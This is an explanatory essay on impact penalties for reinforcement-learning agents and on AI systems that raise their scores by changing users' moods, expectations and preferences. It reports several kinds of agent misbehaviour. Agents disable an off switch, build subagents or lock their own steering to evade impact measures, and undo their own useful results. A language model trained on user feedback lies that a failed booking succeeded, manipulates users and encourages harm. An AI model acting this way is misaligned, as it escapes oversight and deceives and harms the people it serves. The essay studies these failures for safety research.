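To see the incentive, suppose the agent takes the vase off the belt at step 2. Assume it incurs a penalty of 1, after weighting by $\beta$, on every step where the vase's condition or place differs from the baseline, and ignore discounting. If the agent then stays still, the vase remains whole while the baseline vase is broken. The agent incurs the penalty on each of the 19 steps from step 2 to step 20 and ends with $50 - 19 = 31$.

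Now suppose the agent puts the vase back on the belt at step 4, and the vase breaks at step 6. From then on the world matches the baseline, so the penalty applies only on steps 2 to 5 and the agent ends with $50 - 4 = 46$. It keeps the reward for saving the vase even though it then caused the vase to break. This is called offsetting, which means undoing the results of one's own actions to return to the baseline.

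No value of $\beta$ makes the agent save the vase and keep it safe. If the penalty is $p$ per step, keeping the vase safe earns $50 - 19p$ and putting it back on the belt earns $50 - 4p$, which is more for every $p$ above zero. Once $p$ exceeds 12.5, putting it back also has a negative return, so the agent leaves the vase on the belt.

Lindner and colleagues explain that designers usually reward the event that marks a task as complete and give no separate reward for its consequences, although the consequences are often why they wanted the task done. The penalty therefore counts an unbroken vase as one more unrequested change.

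### Doing nothing for one step

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. It is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at its latest step only. In their formula, the penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\sum_{i} \big|Q_{R_i}(s, a) - Q_{R_i}(s, \varnothing)\big|,$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most the agent could collect under auxiliary reward $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now. They divide this sum by a measure of the agent's total ability in that state, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter.

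The agent is now penalized only once for moving the vase, at the step when it does so. From the next step onward, the baseline includes the rescued vase. If taking the vase off the belt and putting it back each incur a penalty of 1, the totals are as follows.

| What the agent does | Total with inaction baseline | Total with stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 |
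| Removes it and keeps it safe | 31 | 49 |
| Removes it and puts it back | 46 | 48 |

Interference also disappears, because an agent that does nothing is never penalized. Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline makes a different assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The starting state is appropriate if the world is already in good order, and the inaction baseline is appropriate if the world would end up that way when left alone. The stepwise baseline allows for people who keep rearranging things in response to the agent.

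But the stepwise baseline branches from a state that the agent has just produced, so it no longer meets the independence condition. If the agent breaks a vase at step 3, the vase is also broken in the baseline from step 4 onward, so the agent is penalized only once and has no reason to repair the damage.

In a world where nothing changes by itself, this baseline gives the agent little room to avoid the penalty. Doing nothing leaves such a world unchanged, so each step's penalty is the distance from the previous state. Under both measures above, these distances add up to at least the distance between the first state and the last. Apart from discounting, then, the agent cannot lower its total penalty by doing damage in small steps. But if things do change by themselves, the agent can start a process that causes damage later. The baseline then includes that damage, so the agent isn't penalized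 for it.

### Damage that arrives later

Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will carry it over the edge. The vase is still whole at the end of that step, so the immediate penalty is small. When the vase later breaks, the stepwise penalty is zero because the vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at its latest step.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. The designer takes the actual state and the baseline state, simulates what would follow each if the agent did nothing more, and compares the two futures. The vase breaks in one and not in the other, so the agent pays when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later time, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues add up the whole future, giving later steps less weight. For a source of value $x$, such as one auxiliary reward, they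 replace the value of a state with

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(s^{(t)}_{t+k}\big),$$

where $s^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ further steps of inaction.

Rollouts can greatly change the size of a penalty. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent will be shut down permanently unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth $1/(1 - 0.996) = 250$. Doing nothing at the first step is still worth 249, because the agent could disable the switch at the second. The penalty for disabling it immediately is therefore 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would make the penalty 250.

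### The 2018 and 2019 experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the three baselines with several distance measures. Their agent learned by trial and error, storing a separate value for each situation in a small grid. It explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, then not at all for the last 1,000. They ran each combination with 20 random seeds and rescaled the results so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant the undesired behaviour. Besides the two belts, they used a puzzle in which the shortest route pushes a box into a corner, where it is stuck for good.

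The results for relative reachability, with discounting and counting only losses, were as follows.

| Environment | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi belt | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase belt | 0.98 | near 1 | 0 | near 1 |
| Box | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

On both belts the agent with no penalty behaved well most of the time, so the penalty caused the interference and the offsetting. Attainable utility gave similar results, except that one version with the inaction baseline sometimes avoided offsetting, probably because learning had not converged. With the simpler measure, how hard it is to return to the baseline, the agent scored 0 on the box puzzle under all three baselines. Moving the box in any direction is irreversible there, so the measure did not distinguish bad moves from harmless ones.

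The inaction baseline avoided offsetting when relative reachability counted only losses of reachability and ignored how long it takes to reach a state. An agent that saves a vase can still break it later, so saving it puts no state permanently out of reach and leaves nothing to offset. However, this version of the measure also ignores every reversible change, however inconvenient.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five environments. Attainable utility with the stepwise baseline and rollouts passed all five tests. With the inaction baseline, the agent failed only the vase test, where it put the vase back on the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, it stopped a pallet on its way to a person and disabled its off switch. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the vase test came from Krakovna and colleagues, and both groups built their environments to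 expose particular failures.

The tuning also favoured the penalties. For each combination, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best on a score that was hidden from the agent and measured what the designer really wanted. Outside the laboratory, a designer who had such a score could reward the agent with it directly. Both groups also used a perfect model of what inaction would lead to in their planning or penalty calculations. Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, so a world of 10,000 states needs 100 million values.

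Researchers have since kept the general form but disagreed about the baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* went back to inaction from the start. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline, because the agent is then penalized only once for each action and never for doing nothing. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, compares what the agent believes about the world just before and just after each action, and defines inaction as leaving the world exactly as it is. In a world that changes by itself, that definition could bring back the problem of the sushi belt, since the agent would be penalized for changes it did not cause.

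### The open door

The case against the stepwise baseline is that people sometimes want an agent to undo what it has done. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the simulated future where the agent does nothing more. This penalty stands whether or not the agent then closes the door. Leaving the door open adds no further penalty, because the vase would now break by default. If the vase is worth 10 and closing the door takes effort worth 1, the agent loses 10 if it leaves the door open and 11 if it closes it. With the inaction baseline, it loses 10 if the vase breaks and only 1 if it closes the door, because the vase is whole in the world where the agent never left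 the house.

So the property that stops the agent from putting the vase back on the belt also stops it from closing the door. Taking the vase off the belt is the point of the task, whereas opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop. Neither baseline contains the information needed to tell these two kinds of action apart.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the inaction baseline, and use it in a method that rewards the agent for being able to complete possible future tasks. Each task consists of reaching some state. Suppose that the agent would need $n$ steps to reach it from the actual state, and $n'$ steps from the state that inaction since the start would have produced. In a world without chance, the reward for that task is

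$$\gamma^{\max(n, n')}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $n' = 3$, the agent earns 0.73 if it can complete the task in three steps or fewer, and 0.59 if it needs five. It gains nothing by making the task easier than it would have been by default, so no policy can earn more of this reward than doing nothing does. This proves that the incentive to interfere is gone. In such a world, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

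In the experiments, the exact version interfered with the sushi in every episode without a baseline and in none with one. A version that estimated the values with a small neural network interfered 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one. In the hardest puzzle, where the exact version ran out of memory, the neural network version caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward.

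To prevent unwanted offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues would change the task reward. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 3 on every step that the vase is off the belt, instead of a single reward of 50. After a penalty of 1, it still gains 2 per step, and it would lose that gain by putting the vase back. They argue that it is reasonable to ask a designer to specify which results belong to the task, even if nobody can list everything the agent should avoid.

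Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore real damage in the rewarded states. Some tasks have no finished state, because rewards arrive throughout. And an agent that keeps receiving rewards after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that designers need a new baseline that allows wanted offsetting and prevents the unwanted kind.

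They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would not be allowed to undo whatever follows from reaching the goal, such as the vase being intact, but could undo its other effects, such as the open door. This requires an accurate graph and a clear goal. They leave open how to handle tasks without a goal state.

A simpler compromise is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. On the belt, the new baseline would begin with the vase already safe. On the shopping trip, no reward arrives between opening the door and reaching the shop, so the agent would still have a reason to close the door. This works only if rewards are rare and arrive when the agent completes part of the task.

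### When inaction is dangerous

A penalty based on inaction gives strange results when doing nothing would be a disaster. Suppose an agent is driving along a winding road, and the car would crash if the agent did nothing at its latest step. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the stepwise baseline would not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, since a crash would spill it anyway. The same baseline would count steering round the bend as a large change from the default.

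Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline should represent a safe policy, and that impact penalties are not ready for tasks that need continuous control until someone can design such a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues instead use the baseline to filter out events that the agent did not cause, so in their view it should show what happens by default, even when that is bad.

The second view is harder to defend for a stepwise baseline. The agent set the car moving, so the crash that would follow inaction is partly the agent's doing. If the car was parked at the start, the inaction baseline compares the trip with leaving it safely parked. That comparison fails only if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving.

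Rollouts have a further problem because they assume that the agent takes one action and then does nothing more. If the agent jumps, for example, the rollout leaves out whatever it would have done to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead. Another option is to imagine that a person takes over. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent against one that always delegates to a human. Kosoy proposed this as a reference for performance, but as a baseline for side effects it would also avoid the crash. Somebody would have to predict what the human would have done.

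Even a safe default can differ from the actual world in many irrelevant ways. Small disturbances can change the weather weeks later, so an agent that compares exact futures may find that every useful action has a huge effect, and therefore do nothing. According to Lindner and colleagues, Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world in coarser terms and comparing probabilities instead of single futures. If a storm is equally likely whether or not the agent acts, it adds nothing to the agent's penalty.

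Averaging over chance events can hide the comparison a designer needs. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a 10% chance that a person enters a room and knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere when this happens, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases. They would therefore compare the agent's world with a default world that has the same chance events, including whether the person comes in. A simulator can do this by reusing its random numbers, but they do not know how to do it outside a simulator.

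Choosing the weight $\beta$ is also hard. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the useful range may be very narrow. A designer might start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something. If the agent is idle above 2.3 and unsafe below 2.1, a designer who lowers the weight from 2.5 to 2.0 will go from an idle agent to an unsafe one and miss the useful range. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight during use, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after safe ones. Their method still needs a safe default action to fall back on.

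### Arranging what one's own inaction leads to

The agents described so far have mostly changed the stepwise baseline as a by-product of their work. A more capable agent could set things up so that doing nothing achieves its goal. Stuart Armstrong gives an example in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). A robot on a grid is rewarded when any robot first presses a blue button, and is penalized for changes in its own ability to get a red button pressed. The parts of a second robot, which Armstrong calls a subagent, lie next to it.

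The first robot builds and programs the second, then does nothing for the rest of the episode. From then on, the first robot's action always matches the stepwise baseline action, so the penalty is zero whatever the second robot does. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, another of Armstrong's posts, shows that this holds for every distance measure, as long as the world is deterministic.

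The first robot still has to avoid a penalty while building the second, so it programs the second to stand still for two turns and then act freely. Attainable utility depends on what the first robot could do if it went straight for the red button. The second robot would not move in time to help or hinder it, so building the second robot leaves the first robot's attainable utility unchanged and incurs no penalty.

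In the comments on that post, a reader objected that rollouts were designed for this kind of delayed effect. Rollouts simulate what the second robot would do while the first stands idle. If the second robot achieves any of the auxiliary goals, building it carries a penalty, and the designer can choose goals that make this likely, such as reaching any state other than the one before construction. A reply pointed out that the plan can still work if this penalty is smaller than the penalty for other ways of doing the job.

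Rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that begins when the second robot is built. The resulting penalty restricts what the second robot does, but not what it is able to do. The first robot is penalized for walking close to the red button, because being close makes the button easier for it to press. The second robot can walk past the button without a penalty, provided that it does not press it and the first robot cannot order it to. If the first robot could shout "go south" and expect the second to obey, the first robot's own ability would increase and the penalty would return, so it has to give up control of the second robot to avoid the penalty.

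The agent may not need a second robot. Armstrong notes that if the first robot can lock its own steering, it can walk past the red button without ever being able to press it. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future choices.

The weakness therefore lies partly in the distance measure. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method both protect the agent's own options, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein's earlier proposal compared a long list of facts about the world. Building a subagent does not help an agent evade that measure under the inaction baseline, because a change counts the same whoever makes it. But under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, even that measure falls to zero once the agent that built the subagent goes idle.

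Nayebi tries to block this route by requiring the first agent to pass on its priorities, including its limit on impact, to every agent it creates. The rule works only if the designer can recognize what counts as a new agent. In some of Armstrong's examples, the second robot needs no intelligence because it only has to travel in a straight line and press the blue button. A rolling boulder, which has no priorities to inherit, could do the same.

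## Can an AI system score better by changing its users?

A recommender or chatbot is often scored by the same people it acts on. Their mood, expectations and preferences are then reference points that the system can influence.

### Three sessions with a mood chatbot

Suppose a chatbot asks a user to rate their mood from 0 to 100 at the start and end of every session, and the developer scores the chatbot by how much the rating improves. The user arrives at 50, and their mood does not change between sessions. One version helps steadily, and the user leaves the three sessions at 70, 75 and 80. Another version brings up a painful subject near the end of session 2, so the user leaves that session at 45 instead of 75, but still leaves session 3 at 80. The low ending raises the gain in session 3 from 5 points to 35, but its effect on the total score depends on how the developer scores the sessions.

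| Scoring rule | Steady help | Low ending in session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain within each session | 20 + 5 + 5 = 30 | 20 − 25 + 35 = 30 |
| Gain within each session, with losses counted as zero | 20 + 5 + 5 = 30 | 20 + 0 + 35 = 55 |
| Mood at the end of each session minus the first reading of 50 | 20 + 25 + 30 = 75 | 20 − 5 + 30 = 45 |

Under the first rule, the chatbot loses 30 points in session 2 and gains 30 back in session 3. The same cancellation makes potential-based shaping safe. Upsetting the user at the end of session 2 does raise the total score if the developer ignores losses, for example by adding up only the sessions that helped. It also raises the total if the chatbot upsets the user just after the last reading of session 2. That session still scores 5 and the next one scores 35, bringing the total to 60.

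Comparing every session with the first reading removes both advantages, because a low start to session 3 no longer raises the score. But the chatbot scores 75 whether or not it upsets the user after the last reading, so it has no reason to avoid doing so.

The chatbot can still raise its score by lowering the fixed reading before scoring begins, as with the tutor's first test. A fixed reading also becomes outdated. If the user would have recovered to 65 by session 3 without help, half of that session's 30 points did not come from the chatbot.

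### Expectations

Satisfaction ratings involve a comparison even when nobody takes a first reading. In 1980 the marketing researcher Richard Oliver proposed the expectancy-disconfirmation model, in which a customer's satisfaction depends on what they expected and on how far the product exceeded or fell short of it. In a simple linear version, satisfaction is

$$S = aE + b(P - E) = bP + (a - b)E,$$

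where $E$ is the quality the customer expected, $P$ is the quality they perceived, and $a$ and $b$ are positive weights. If $b$ is larger than $a$, a system can raise its ratings by lowering expectations. With $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.6$ and a perceived quality of 7, a customer who expected 8 has a satisfaction of 1.0, and one who expected 5 has a satisfaction of 2.2. A chatbot could get this effect by exaggerating how hard a request is. If $a$ is larger than $b$, it does better by promising too much.

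Some evidence links high expectations to high ratings. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned them a partner at random. People who had chosen the AI expected more support from it than the others did. They also rated their conversations with it more highly, although a language model graded the AI's messages as equally empathetic in both groups. The ratings therefore reflected something about the users as well as the service. But the experiment randomized partners, not expectations, so it cannot show that high expectations caused the high ratings.

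### Bob and the conspiracy content

A system that can change what people want raises a harder problem, because the people it has changed may sincerely approve of the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), which adds a set of cognitive states to the states and actions of an ordinary decision problem. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers everything about a person that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another.

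In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob gives the content a reward of −100 and doing nothing a reward of 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives the content +100 and doing nothing −100.

Suppose the designer adds up Bob's rewards as he feels them at each step:

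$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H),$$

where $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system plans. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximize it, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

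If the system always shows the content, natural Bob rates the first step and influenced Bob rates the rest, so the total over $H$ steps is $-100 + 100(H-1)$. Doing nothing earns $10H$. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 versus 0), but showing the content scores higher over three (100 versus 30), and its lead grows with every further step. A stronger objection from natural Bob would only increase the number of steps needed. If he rated the content −1,000, showing it would score higher from the thirteenth step.

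Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for worlds with two sets of preferences and no chance events, where the change of preferences is permanent. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than before it, a system that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough horizon will cause the change.

The argument that influencing Bob is right because he ends up happier by his own account assumes that 100 points from influenced Bob mean as much as 100 from natural Bob. Philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons. One could let natural Bob's objection grow with the horizon so that it always outweighs the later rewards, but influenced Bob could then raise his ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop escalating.

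We can't tell from the rewards alone whether the influence is good. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same rewards, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. She dislikes being nudged to exercise, but is glad of the nudges once she has started. Many people would approve of influencing Diana and object to influencing Bob, but a rule based only on the rewards has to treat them alike.

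Shortening the horizon would protect Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. A recommender that optimizes only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because clickbait gets more clicks now and the loss of trust comes later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

### Eight answers to whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which mostly differ in whose preferences they use to score each step. Their example of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that some objectives that protect Bob fail in other cases. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he doesn't pursue it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. The table shows what the best policy under each objective does if Bob starts in his natural state and Derek starts out ambitious.

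| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the user has at that step | Influences him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Those the user has at the end | Influences him | Pushes him into poetry, then stops at the last step |
| Initial reward | Those the user had at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had at that step without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
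| Constrained real-time reward | Those the user has at that step, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Those the user has at that step, with a horizon of one | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | Depends on the designer's choice |
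| ParetoUD | All sets the user could come to have, none of which may prefer inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward gives the system even more freedom than real-time reward, because Bob's original preferences no longer count. Even with a single step, the system scores highest by influencing him, since influenced Bob rates that step at 100 and natural Bob would have rated inaction at 10. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

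Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD influence neither man, mainly because they restrict the system severely. Under constrained real-time reward, doing nothing is the best policy in most of the paper's examples. ParetoUD accepts a policy only if every version of the user rates it at least as highly as inaction, then looks for one that no other acceptable policy improves on. Natural Bob and influenced Bob agree on so little that only inaction qualifies. Inaction is a poor result for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, since people use such systems to change. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

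### Keeping the first preferences

Initial reward looks like the obvious remedy. It scores every step by the preferences $\theta_0$ that the user had at the start:

$$U_{\text{IR}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_0}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H).$$

The system cannot change $\theta_0$ afterwards, so it gains nothing by making the user easier to please. A developer would be using roughly this objective if they learned a model of someone's preferences once and then trained a system to satisfy that model.

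Users are also part of the world the system acts on. Their preferences affect what they do, which affects the score. Fixing the reference point removes the reward for moving it, but the system can still score better by changing the user or preventing the user from changing.

Carroll and colleagues use the term "reward lock-in" for a system keeping someone in the preferences it first recorded. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences. Judged by those preferences, showing him conspiracy content earns 100 per step and doing nothing earns −100. If he later loses interest on his own, the highest-scoring policy is to draw him back in, even though he now objects. This is like knocking the sushi off the belt to preserve the starting state, except that the system is interfering with a person's mind. Regularly updating the record may not help, because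 if the system has kept Bob interested in conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them.

The same paper uses the cooking game *Overcooked* to show how a system might do this. A robot and a person make soup together, and each soup needs three onions and one plate. At first the person enjoys carrying only plates, but every onion they put in a pot makes them like handling onions more. Under initial reward, the robot has an incentive to stop them from ever picking up an onion, even when it is on their way and would help the team, because someone who liked onions would carry fewer plates and the initial preferences give credit only for plates. Under real-time reward, the robot has an incentive to make the person like onions, because each soup has three onions to enjoy and only one plate. It can do this by blocking the plates until the person's preferences change.

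Initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it was meant to respect. Derek's first preferences favour a life of poetry, so the system gets him to write and keeps him writing. He then rates every step at −10, but those ratings don't count because initial reward uses only his first preferences.

A less plausible example from the paper shows the mechanism more clearly. A man drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the system makes him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, which raises his reward from −1 to 0 by his original preferences. By his new preferences, his reward is −5, because he is anxious and still drinks less than he wants.

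A system could instead make a new plan at every step, using the user's current preferences and assuming they will not change. It would stop encouraging Derek once he was unhappy, but it would still have made him a poet.

### Preferences without the system

People change their minds without any help from AI, so a fairer reference point might be what they would have wanted by now if the system had not existed. The natural shifts objective scores each step by these preferences, weighted by how likely they are:

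$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. If Bob would have lost interest in conspiracies by himself, the system no longer gains by holding him back. The change resembles the step from a starting-state baseline to an inaction baseline.

It shares some of the weaknesses of initial reward. Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the system still pushes him into poetry. The objective also gives no credit for improving a person's preferences. If a reading tutor taught a child to love books, the outcome would still be scored by the preferences of a child who found them dull. Path-specific objectives instead try to exclude credit for results that come from changes in the user's preferences.

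In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had already used a simulation to try natural shifts as a safeguard. An induced preference shift is a change that a recommender causes in what users want. To approximate natural shifts, which would happen without a recommender, the researchers simulated users who received random selections of items. This removes the recommender's choices, although a random feed may still affect people.

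The simulated users follow a model from economics in which people drift towards preferences that they expect the available content to satisfy. The users all start with similar tastes. They choose less randomly at two other points in the range of possible tastes, so a recommender that moves them there can get more engagement. Carroll and colleagues compared short-sighted recommenders, which maximize immediate engagement, with ones trained by reinforcement learning over ten steps. They trained each kind once on engagement alone and once on the sum of three scores for the chosen items, based respectively on the user's current, initial and natural preferences.

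| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, all three scores | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning on engagement alone gave the highest engagement, but the items users chose had no value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but not as far. Adding the other two scores largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement by 30%.

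A company would not know its users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model's estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but were too high for the worst one, which was trained on engagement alone with users the model simulated. Its estimated total across the three scores was 7.17, but its true total was 3.36. Real records would make estimation harder, because the "initial" preferences would come from users whose tastes an earlier recommender had already shaped.

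The simulation shows that a system can act on this incentive, but not how often real systems do. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built it so that reinforcement learning would exploit the users, and they warn that this would not happen in every real setting. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much systems manipulate users' preferences in practice.

### When training finds the incentive

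Two years earlier, Krueger and colleagues had named the broader phenomenon auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a news recommender can improve its accuracy by getting better at predicting clicks, or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict.

They designed two "unit tests" to see which training methods lead a learner to use such opportunities. The tests are so simple that any learner with access to the incentive should act on it. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that are zero on average. Zero is the best guess for both, but guessing more than 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict next time.

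In the other test, the learner plays against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses 0.5 points now and gains 1 point in the next round. The designer has set it to maximize only its points in the current round, so it should never cooperate. A learner that cooperates gives up points now to create a better starting position, as the mood chatbot does when it ends a session with the user in a low mood.

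Learners with ordinary training almost always passed both tests, but many failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, the copying procedure from the tutoring example. Each learner still optimised only for the current round, but the copying favoured learners whose earlier actions had improved their later rounds. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent copying.

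Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, can cause the same behavior as population-based training, even without any copying. It cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three out of five runs. It rarely changed its move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, which made cooperation seem more profitable than it was.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. Many learners train in parallel copies of the same environment and trade places after each step, so a learner that sacrifices points to improve its environment leaves the benefit to the next learner. For the mood chatbot, this would mean sending each user to a different version every session. In the unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, except in small populations with very frequent copying,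 where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping did not work well in a simulated news service. Users in the simulation become more interested in whatever kind of article they see at the top, and types of user who dislike the top articles visit less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. Among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, those with population-based training had changed their users more than equally accurate ones without it. Swapping may have failed partly because any recommender in this simulation changes its users, whether or not it gains by doing so.

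Language models trained on user ratings have since learned comparable behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In two of the four settings, the model mostly exploited what users already wanted, learning to agree with their political views, however extreme, and to encourage those who wanted to take drugs or steal.

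In the other two settings, the model influenced the users. Some users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did had a good experience in the simulation and gave higher ratings, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic. Other users asked for a booking that the software then failed to make. The model often lied that it had succeeded, but sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, which could make users less keen to go and so less likely to complain about the failed booking. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

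The attempted remedies partly failed. Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Mixing in safety data hardly reduced the harmful encouragement, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data.

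The behaviour can also be selective. In the setting with drugs and theft, the model learned to encourage only the users who would reward it for this, even when they were just 2% of users. It behaved normally with everyone else, and its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change.

In these experiments, models acted on the incentive, but the users were simulated and the conversations lasted one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The results therefore provide little evidence about slow changes in what people want.

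### Measurements with real users

Ratings from real users create a similar incentive. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

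In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Training on these ratings alone would tend to favour such conversations. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores responses for use in training. Its developers had trained it to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the riskier response higher.

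The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This could mean the assistant learned from its ratings, but a change in who gives feedback, or in how much people trust AI, could produce the same trend. The study found an incentive in data from a deployed system but did not show that the system acts on it. Showing that would require comparing versions trained with and without the ratings and measuring what happens to their users.

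Shi and colleagues provide more direct evidence that chatbots change what people want. They randomly assigned participants to a five-minute conversation with an AI or a person, then asked whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger the next time they had an emotional experience to share. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Because the assignment was random, the conversations caused the difference.

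However, this compares talking to an AI with talking to a human, rather than with having no conversation. Judging from the study's group sizes, about 68% of the people assigned to the AI had chosen an AI beforehand, as had about 62% of those assigned to a person. Preference for AI therefore rose by about 2 percentage points after talking to an AI and fell by about 17 after talking to a human, so most of the gap comes from people who came to like talking to human strangers more.

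Expectations moved much more. On average, participants who talked to the AI rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected. Among those who had wanted a human, the conversation raised opinions of the AI's support to the initial level of people who had chosen AI. People who wanted a human and got one received less support than they expected. In Oliver's terms, a good conversation with an AI raises the standard for the next one, so a chatbot scored on how far it exceeds expectations would be less able to repeat a high score.

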